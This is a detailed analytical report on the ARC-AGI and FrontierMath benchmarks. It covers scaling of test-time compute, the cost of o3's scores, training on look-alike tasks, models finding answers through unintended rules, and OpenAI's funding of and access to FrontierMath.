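The method solved 50 percent of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. The best prompt solved 30 percent with 1,024 programs and no repairs, so reaching 50 percent by sampling alone would have taken nearly seven more doublings, or about 100,000 programs per task. With the repair step, the method reached 50 percent using about 3,000 extra attempts. Greenblatt attributed many of the remaining failures to GPT-4o's weak vision, since it often misread the colours in larger grids.

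Greenblatt first presented the result as a large improvement on the record of 34 percent. Commenters pointed out that this record was set on the private tasks, and that the same older system had scored more than 50 percent on the public ones. Greenblatt agreed and corrected the post. Contamination was also a worry, because the public tasks were on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents AI developers use as training data.

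The organisers then tested his method on a semi-private set, where ARC Prize reports a score of 43 percent with 2,048 programs per task. At 3 points per doubling, cutting the programs from 8,000 to about 2,000 should lower the score by about 6 points, so 43 percent is close to what one would expect if the new tasks were no harder for the system than the public ones. The estimate is rough, since scores on 100 tasks easily vary by 5 points through chance, but the match is decent evidence that contamination explained little of the result.

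Greenblatt and Chollet disagreed about what the result meant. Chollet had said that language models do not learn once their training ends. Greenblatt replied that picking the best of a few thousand programs works only if the programs are already close to the right one. Random Python code would never succeed, he argued, so GPT-4o must be learning something from the demonstrations as it reads them. Chollet classed the method as program search guided by a language model, an approach he had long recommended. Both descriptions seem right, since the model supplied good guesses and the search made up for their unreliability.

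Greenblatt spent six days on prompts and grid descriptions. That work is harder to credit to GPT-4o, because it is the developer preparation that Chollet wanted to exclude.

The method carries over to other tasks only where a computer can check answers quickly, and most work offers no such check. ARC's demonstrations provide one, as automatic tests can in programming, where an earlier system, AlphaCode, had used up to a million attempts per problem. Greenblatt himself thought ARC was a poor measure of progress towards transformative AI, because this kind of effort could raise scores a great deal without helping on more important tasks. He preferred tests that put AI systems in the role of research engineers.

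### Training on the test task

The best contest entries of 2024 used test-time training, which uses a task's demonstrations to adjust a model's weights just before it answers. Jack Cole of MindsAI had pioneered this on ARC with a small language model. Chollet told Patel that such a model would score 1 or 2 percent without the adjustment.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, took the method apart to see which pieces mattered. Their system starts from a language model that has already trained on generated look-alike tasks. For each test task it then does the following:

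1. Hide the output of one demonstration and treat that demonstration as a question, with the others as examples. Doing this for each demonstration in turn gives a few practice tasks with known answers.
2. Multiply the practice tasks by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train a small set of extra weights on these practice tasks, and use them for this task only.
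4. Answer several flipped and rotated versions of the test input, turn the answers back, and submit the two that win a vote.

In the red and blue example, rotating the demonstrations by a quarter turn produces grids where red moves up or down towards blue. The model therefore trains on vertical moves, which the original demonstrations lacked.

On a sample of 80 tasks, test-time training raised a small model's accuracy about sixfold. Leaving out the flips, rotations and other transformations reduced the number of solved tasks by 55 percent, and training on single input-output pairs instead of whole practice tasks reduced it by 38 percent. A larger model with 8 billion parameters solved 53 percent of the public evaluation tasks, and 61.9 percent when combined with a program-search system.

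Much of this gain depended on what the developers knew about ARC. They knew that a rotated puzzle usually follows the same kind of rule, and they had generated suitable tasks for the earlier training. Chollet similarly pointed out that Cole's system had trained on millions of generated puzzles, whereas a five-year-old does well without having seen any. But he was impressed by the adjustment step, because it let a model learn something new while taking the test.

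Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly language-based reasoning tasks, using ten examples per task and none of the grid transformations. Accuracy rose from 50.5 to 57.8 percent, with gains of 20 to 50 points on a few tasks with unusual formats or strict structural rules. So the basic idea helps elsewhere, though much less than on ARC. Its gains also shrank on harder puzzles in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the next year's winner, which built on the ARChitects' system, scored 24 percent on the successor test.

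### Flaws in the hidden set

In December 2024 the organisers acknowledged that many of the private tasks had been too easy to solve by brute force. The best entry of 2020 had solved only about 20 percent of them, but that year's entries together had solved 49 percent, all using some form of program search. The organisers concluded that about half of the set was of little use for measuring progress towards AGI. Six months earlier, Chollet had said that the 2020 contest revealed "no obvious shortcut". That was a fair reading of the winning score, but the pooled results show that different libraries of operations had solved different tasks.

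Comparing the pooled 49 percent with the 53.5 percent that won in 2024 is a little unfair to the winner, because the pooled figure counts a task as solved if any one of hundreds of entries got it right. A single program would also have needed a way to choose the right answer among them. Mitchell's figure of 31 percent for the top two entries combined is a better guide to what brute force could achieve in practice, and the 2024 winner scored well above that.

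The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in all four contests, and they warned that the thousands of scores they had reported could have leaked information about the tasks. Nobody showed that a team had exploited this. For the successor test, they planned to use one hidden set for scores during the contest and another for the final ranking.

Another problem is that most tasks have only one test grid, so a solver can pass with a slightly wrong rule. In the example, "put red directly above blue" gives the correct test answer. *PotARCin* (2026), written after leading models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, therefore examines whether a solver can apply the rule it inferred to closely related grids.

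### What a solution was supposed to mean

In November 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver would represent "the ability to program an AI from ...". He expected such a solver to work on a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He also called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the 1973 hope that progress in computer chess would lead to broader abilities.

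On 11 June 2024, the day the million-dollar contest opened, Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80 percent within a year would mean that language models were on track to AGI. Chollet answered that it would depend on the method. If developers trained a model on millions of similar puzzles, he said, "you're still using memorization." He said a system that reached the score after training only on core knowledge would not be AGI in itself, but would probably be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI".

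The contest's publicity left out this condition. In autumn 2024 the ARC Prize home page called the test "the only formal benchmark of AGI" and announced: "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." The grand prize required a score of 85 percent within the computing limits, and no rule forbade training on look-alike tasks. Leading entries did train on them, so even a score of 85 percent would not have made them the milestone Chollet described. Forecasters who used ARC to judge progress had to choose between relying on a score anyone could check and applying a training condition that outsiders often could not verify.

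That December, ARC Prize (2024) described the contest as an experiment to find out whether AGI needed new ideas. The organisers have some support on this narrower question. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without any reasoning or adaptation at test time. Greenblatt had expected the test to be one of many that larger models would simply solve. OpenAI's o3, which passed 85 percent in December 2024, combined a large model with a great deal of computation on each puzzle.

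## OpenAI's o3 and the price of a high score, December 2024 to 2025

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers). ARC Prize had tested a preview version on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, answering directly, had scored 5 percent. The higher score beat the 85 percent target, but o3 was not eligible for the grand prize, which had strict limits on computation.

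### Two scores and three prices

The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The costs are ARC Prize's revised figures from a year later.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples (separate attempts) per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public evaluation tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
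| Tokens used on the semi-private tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. The larger run therefore made far more attempts, each of about the same length.

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost. It first put the smaller run at about $20 a task, which implies about $3,400 for the larger one. In March 2025 it began using the price of o1-pro, which was then OpenAI's most expensive model. This raised the estimates to about $200 a task for the smaller run and as much as $30,000 for the larger one, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which gave the figures in the table. For comparison, it had paid people about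 $5 a task.

The smaller run took first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000. The 100 semi-private tasks alone would have cost about $20,000 at the March price, but they cost $2,680 at the December 2025 price. Whether the smaller run had kept within the limit therefore depended on which of OpenAI's prices ARC Prize applied to the same computation. The larger run, the only one to beat the 85 percent target, was far over the limit at every price.

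### How more computation raises a score

A reasoning model can use extra computation to write a longer chain of reasoning, so it can try a rule on each demonstration and discard the rule if it fails. It can also attempt the puzzle many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The system must then choose which answers to submit, by a vote or by having another model rate the attempts. OpenAI did not explain how o3 did this. ARC Prize guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning with the help of an evaluator model.

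Choosing the right answer from many attempts is hard. Greenblatt could test Python programs on the demonstrations, but a computer cannot run reasoning written in ordinary language. A vote works only if the right answer is more common than the wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 10 percent of its attempts, and no single wrong grid appears in more than 3 percent. In six attempts, the right grid has only an 11 percent chance of appearing at least twice. In 1,024 attempts, it should appear about 102 times, against about 31 for the most common wrong grid, so a vote will almost certainly find it. But if two wrong grids each appear in 15 percent of attempts, extra attempts only make it more certain that they will fill both permitted answers.

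In a second invented example, a model takes a test of 100 puzzles. It always solves 40 of them. It solves each of another 20 in one attempt out of 10, each of another 20 in one out of 100, and each of the last 20 in one out of 1,000. Each attempt costs $1, and the system always picks out a right answer if it produces one.

| Attempts per puzzle | Cost of the whole test | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
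| 1 | $100 | 42% |
| 10 | $1,000 | 55% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 75% |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. It solves more puzzles with each tenfold increase in spending, so its score climbs steadily on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis and flattens only near the top. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that brute-force search can produce the same kind of line. He guesses that o1, the model before o3, was doing better than brute force, but thinks OpenAI's published figures give little evidence of it.

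The preview of o3 gained 11.8 points from a 172-fold increase in computation, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. If its score rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase, it would have scored about 81 percent at $260 a task and passed 85 percent at about $1,500. Greenblatt's 3 points per doubling come to about 10 points per tenfold increase, but that was at lower scores, where more solvable puzzles remained. Vahdati and colleagues estimate 15 points per tenfold increase, but they compare different published systems, so their figure reflects better methods as well as more spending.

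With no limit on spending, the model in the example can pass any target. A pass then shows only that it has some chance of solving the hard puzzles and that somebody was willing to pay. With a limit of $10 a puzzle, its score stays at 55 percent until the model improves or computation gets cheaper. A model that solved puzzles in each of the harder groups ten times as often would score 75 percent at the same limit. A forecaster who wants a target that indicates ability should therefore specify a limit along with the score, preferably in tokens or computation rather than dollars, since developers can change their prices.

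Spending alone does not explain o3's result. It scored 75.7 percent with six samples per task, while Greenblatt's method had reached 43 percent with 2,048 GPT-4o programs per task. Comparing these counts understates o3's computation, because each of its samples was very long. But earlier that year, ARC Prize had estimated that beating the test with Greenblatt's approach would take more than 100 million programs per task. Chollet revised his view of AI progress after seeing o3's results, and wrote that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

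Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even the larger run missed about 9 percent of the public evaluation tasks. A large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could by then score 81 percent on the private tasks, which was closer to the target than the contest's winning score.

### The dispute over preparation

ARC Prize labelled the preview "tuned" because OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75 percent of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score was due to ARC data.

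OpenAI's staff played down the training. One employee wrote that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not trained the final model further for ARC. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman seemed to say that the company targeted the test but had done no specific work on it, though he broke off and listeners disagreed about the wording. Chollet said that the public training tasks existed to be trained on, and that as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated look-alike tasks.

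The employee's statement may be true, but it leaves open how much the puzzles helped. A few hundred puzzles are enough to teach a model the format and the kinds of rules to expect, even if they make up a very small share of its training data. Their effect also depends on how OpenAI used them. OpenAI did not say whether it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. If it did, 300 puzzles could have provided many thousands of practice attempts.

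The training also makes o3's score harder to compare with others. Critics objected to comparing it with the scores of general-purpose models that had not been trained for ARC. The Kaggle entries are a fairer comparison in this respect, because their developers had also trained them on ARC tasks, though with far less computation.

Memorised answers probably contributed little to the o3 preview's scores. It scored 7 points higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones in the smaller run, and 4 points higher in the larger run, differences that could easily be due to chance. However, this comparison cannot show whether the model had practised on ARC puzzles in general.

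OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, but ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles were on the web.

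The gap between the preview's 76 percent and the released o3's 53 percent does not isolate the effect of ARC training, because the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and given less computation, and all of these changes could have lowered the score. The result is more useful for testing the claim that ARC training explained o3's success. Without direct training on ARC, the released model still reached 53 percent, while systems that wrote a single chain of reasoning had typically levelled off at about 30. About two-thirds of the rise from GPT-4o's 5 percent to the preview's 76 therefore did not require training on the 300 puzzles.

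### Right answers from unintended rules

A score also doesn't show how a model found its answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. It has 480 test items, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The team included Melanie Mitchell, who had written about the million-dollar contest.

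The researchers gave the items to the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to produce the output grid and state the rule behind it in words. They sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the rule the designers intended, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that did not fit them. The human answers and rules came from an earlier study.

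In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours, sort them by code number and return the one with the second-lowest number. The code numbers are arbitrary labels that let a model read the grid as text, but the rule fitted every demonstration and happened to give the right answer.

The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text, worked at medium effort and could run Python code. The last three columns break down only the correct answers.

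| | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27 percent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19 percent of people's rules. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would almost match o3's. That is unlikely, since unclear rules were often badly explained or missing, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 points.

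The same data suggest that o3 lost many points by using shortcuts. It gave the right grid for about 96 percent of items (264 of 275) when it stated the intended rule, but for only about 55 percent (76 of 137) when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Because such shortcuts failed nearly half the time, the score overstates o3's grasp of the concepts by less than it would if they always worked.

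Scores could also understate how well a model understood the puzzles. When o3 saw the grids as images, as people had, it produced the correct grid for only 29.2 percent of items but stated the intended rule for 40 percent. It often understood the puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid, sometimes because it misjudged the grid's size.

A model's stated rule may not be how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether the grids matched the stated rules, and the two matched in more than 90 percent of the cases they examined. The study did not include the o3 preview or any high-effort runs, and shortcuts may be less common on the harder ARC puzzles. It is good evidence that a model can reach a correct grid through a shortcut, but it does not show how many of the preview's correct answers came from shortcuts.

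A later paper, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models with public weights can apply a rule repeatedly, using 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. Occasional slips cannot explain the 23 percent figure, since a solver that knew every rule but failed on 5 percent of grids would still solve all ten about 60 percent of the time. Most ARC tasks have only one test grid, so they do not test this consistency.

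Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of more general understanding. Inside Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns of activity even when the grids looked quite different. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers.

### The fall in price

After o3's announcement, Ord argued that its cost made the result less impressive than it seemed. Many people replied that the price would soon fall. When Ord checked in April 2025, the estimated cost had instead risen tenfold (Ord, 2025).

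By the end of the year, those people had been proved right. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a task. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, ARC Prize compared this with about $4,500 a task for the o3 preview and called it a 390-fold gain in efficiency within a year. The fall in cost is the best reply to the charge that OpenAI had simply bought its score, because it means the larger o3 run was an early sign of what models would soon do for far less money.

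The figure of 390 exaggerates the change. Vahdati and colleagues argue that the saving came largely from running fewer samples in parallel rather than from more efficient reasoning. With six samples, the o3 preview cost $26 a task. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little under half as much and had an error rate of 9.5 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for that o3 run.

Their caveat goes too far if it implies that little had improved. With six samples instead of 1,024, o3 scored almost 12 points lower. A later model that beats o3's 1,024-sample score with little compute must be finding and choosing right answers more efficiently, so the smaller number of samples is partly a result of better reasoning.

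Some of the fall also reflects how companies set prices. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80 percent without changing the model (Willison, 2025). OpenAI credited work on running the model more efficiently. The starting figure of $4,500 is also an estimate, based on the price of o3-pro. If ARC Prize had kept using the o1-pro price, the same comparison would have shown a fall of about 2,600-fold.

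Prices kept falling at OpenAI and other developers. By early 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 percent at $1.88 a task, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7 percent at 17 cents, far below the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people.

A low price per task does not rule out heavy preparation, however, because it excludes the cost of training. A developer can pay once to train a model on many similar puzzles and then answer each new one cheaply. A falling price could therefore reflect general progress, heavy preparation or both.

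One small experiment suggests that preparation played some part. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, at medium effort, the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with the usual digits 0 to 9 standing for colours. They also replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle the same. Accuracy fell from 77 to 63 percent in one pair of runs and from 81 to 67 percent in another. The researchers concluded that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the digits. That may not explain the whole 14-point drop, because digits are also much more common than rows of punctuation in the other tables and grids that a language model learns from.

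## FrontierMath and developers who pay for tests, 2024 to 2025

When OpenAI announced o3, it also reported that the model had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2 percent. The dispute over ARC-AGI-1 was about training on public puzzles, but the concern with FrontierMath was that OpenAI had paid for the test, owned the problems and had the solutions to most of them. The full terms did not become public until a month after the announcement.

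### How the problems were made

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Each problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a computer could check. One public sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

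A model working on a FrontierMath problem can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, and a script compares this with the stored solution. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so FrontierMath uses large numbers or complicated mathematical objects as answers. Reviewers checked that a guess had less than a 1 percent chance of being right.

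The script doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can score without a proof or with a method the problem's author did not intend. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the mathematician Jay Pantone found models had solved two of his problems by numerical shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, another model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

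Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. The true rate was much higher. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems in June 2026.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, contains research-level mathematics. At the launch, Epoch AI quoted the Fields Medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers on how hard the problems were, but they had been looking at research-level examples, so someone who remembered their comments could easily have read too much into a score of 25 percent. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that o3 had solved problems in all three of the original tiers but probably still struggled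 with the hardest.

Epoch AI tested six language models for the launch, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2 percent of the problems. The best models were already scoring above 90 percent on older mathematics tests such as GSM8K.

### Who paid and who knew

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch AI published in January 2025, sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission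 to disclose the company's involvement publicly.

Epoch AI asked for that permission before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December it added a sentence to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions.

In January one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most had believed that their work would stay private and only Epoch AI would use it. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. Some might have refused to work for OpenAI because they distrusted the company or did not want to help make AI more capable.

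Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, apologised and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's funding. The contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation had disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked.

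The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). He wanted to know whether the company had trained on the problems, directly or through material derived from them. Because of the secrecy, forecasters who chose FrontierMath as a signpost in November 2024 could not have known that one of the developers most likely to set a record on it already had the answers.

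### A spoken promise and an unfinished holdout set

Besiroglu said in January that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that there was a holdout set the company had not seen.

Outsiders could not read the terms of a verbal agreement, and even a written one would have been hard to enforce, since OpenAI does not publish its training data. The promise also left OpenAI free to use the problems to choose between experimental versions of a model. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, later wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". His statement covers only those two models, but the timing makes it plausible, because the mathematicians seem to have started writing the problems only around September 2024, three months before the o3 announcement.

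At about the time Besiroglu cited the holdout set, Glazer said that Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the new set.

The final holdout set protects Tier 4 better than the other tiers. OpenAI has all 290 private questions in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI withholds only the other 53 solutions, so OpenAI could in principle hire mathematicians to solve those questions or generate training problems on the same topics. There is no evidence that it has done either. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private questions and their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the solutions for the other 20.

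Even those 20 are semi-private at best. Epoch AI once ran GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by hand through the ChatGPT website. It has taken more care with some other developers' models. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's computers for data security.

### Epoch AI's test of the released o3

Epoch AI tested o3 on FrontierMath when OpenAI released it in April 2025. The model scored about 10 percent, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored between 15 and 19 percent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

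Several differences may explain the gap between 25 and 10 percent. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more test-time compute, and its research chief Mark Chen had said at the December launch that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The models were also different. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the later set of 290.

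If the later set contained all of the earlier problems, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if the model had failed every added problem, it would have scored nearly 16 percent on the larger set. The rest of the gap must come mostly from differences in the model and in how each organisation ran it, but nobody has published a test that separates these two causes.

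The lower score is mild evidence that OpenAI had not trained o3 on the solutions. A model that had memorised them would probably have scored far above 10 percent, even in a cheaper version. But Epoch AI took no part in the December run, and it tested a different version of the model in April, so the 25 percent figure still depends on OpenAI's own report.

Later results made that figure easier to believe. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that by October 2025 GPT-5 had scored 29 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 in one of Epoch AI's own runs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports the same score for Google's model, and Google had no access to the solutions. A forecaster who accepted OpenAI's score in December 2024 therefore had to wait less than a year for supporting results that did not depend on OpenAI.

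### Scores on seen and held-out problems

If access to the solutions helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three of the models. In the figures for GPT-5 Pro, which come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a problem counts as solved if the model got it right in either of two runs. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

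| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

GPT-5.2 Pro failed 23 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which rules out the simplest suspicion, that it had memorised the answers. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting.

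But if the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3 percent of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7 percent of the time. The held-out problems are probably easier, which could hide a benefit from access. Suppose a model would solve 50 percent of the held-out problems and, without access, 10 percent of the others. If access raised the 10 percent to 18 percent, the result would still look like GPT-5.2 Pro's. Other companies' results on the same two groups would provide a check, but Epoch AI's announcements do not give that breakdown.

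Tiers 1 to 3 offer a fairer comparison, because Epoch AI picked the withheld solutions at random. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the 95 percent margin of error runs from 4 points lower to 25 points higher. As Epoch AI says, the difference could easily be chance. But a comparison this small would also miss a real 10-point advantage about three times out of four. The holdout set is therefore too small to reliably detect a modest advantage, though it can reveal large-scale cheating.

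All of these comparisons also predate the June 2026 correction, so an unknown number of the failures in the table may be due to faulty problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* shows that the best score on the corrected version of Tier 4 is now 100 percent. A perfect score includes the held-out problems, so the question of access matters less for that tier.

### What else a developer's money can affect

When a developer pays for a test, using it during development may matter more than having access to the answers, although access is the most obvious danger. A company that has the problems can score dozens of small experimental models in a week, while its rivals have to ask Epoch AI for each result. Some of the LessWrong commenters feared this advantage most, because it could speed up AI development as well as distort a score.

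OpenAI can run FrontierMath whenever it chooses. It ran ChatGPT Agent on the benchmark 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the results. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used such runs to guide development, and McAleese denied that it did so for o1 and o3. The holdout set would reveal only part of the effect of such use, because a change that made a model better at short-answer mathematics would raise its score on the holdout problems as well as the others.

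A funder can also influence what gets tested. OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money to FrontierMath, and Epoch AI states in its report on 2025 that OpenAI commissioned Tier 4 too. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the topics. If it had steered the problems towards its own models' strengths, other companies' models should have lagged behind, but Deep Think equalled GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 and finished one problem behind GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4.

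Money may have more influence over which tests exist. FrontierMath covers only the part of mathematics where problems have short answers that a script can check. Deep Think set records on it, but Epoch AI did not see the model solve any of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that needed more creativity or more intricate proofs. Epoch AI says it chose to make a mathematics test because this would clarify how well AI can reason about new problems, so OpenAI may have had no influence on the format. But a test that no company wanted to advertise might have struggled to find a sponsor.

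The evidence is strongest for selective publication, at least of the funding. Because OpenAI controlled disclosure, the public learned of its funding on the same day as its record score. OpenAI also did not explain what settings had produced that score. It continued to advertise its FrontierMath results, citing a score of 40.3 percent when it promoted GPT-5.2 as a tool for scientists.

There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed results. Epoch AI was free to publish o3's 10 percent score, and did. It has also published poor results from tests that other developers paid for. xAI paid it to test Grok 4, which scored 2 percent on Tier 4, though network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI says that it signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result. Google commissioned the evaluation of Deep Think on similar terms. A developer can still avoid embarrassment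 by not commissioning a test, without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Other arrangements and later rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, which owned its puzzles, had a more distant relationship with OpenAI when it tested o3. But the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, appeared on OpenAI's launch broadcast and spoke of working with the company on the next version of the test.

Developers also write their own tests, which gives them control over the questions, the scoring and the decision to publish. Some of the results they have published are unflattering. OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33 percent of the questions on PersonQA, its internal test of facts about people, and that o4-mini did so on 48 percent, about three times the rate of the older o1. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test based on professional work, on which a model from its rival Anthropic came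 first. A company has some reason to publish such results, since they make its favourable ones more credible, but outsiders still cannot check the scores if they cannot run the test.

Epoch AI changed its rules after the dispute. In June 2025 it said that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future tests and to give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the tests or by letting any company pay to use them. It also promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to name the funders whenever it released a test. These promises did not apply to Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned.

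Epoch AI now lists its funders and clients on a page titled *Funders*. The companies that have paid for work include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and the page lists a 2026 contract with OpenAI for an audit of FrontierMath's data. It gives dollar amounts for most donations but not for company contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on developers' money.

### The case for developer funding

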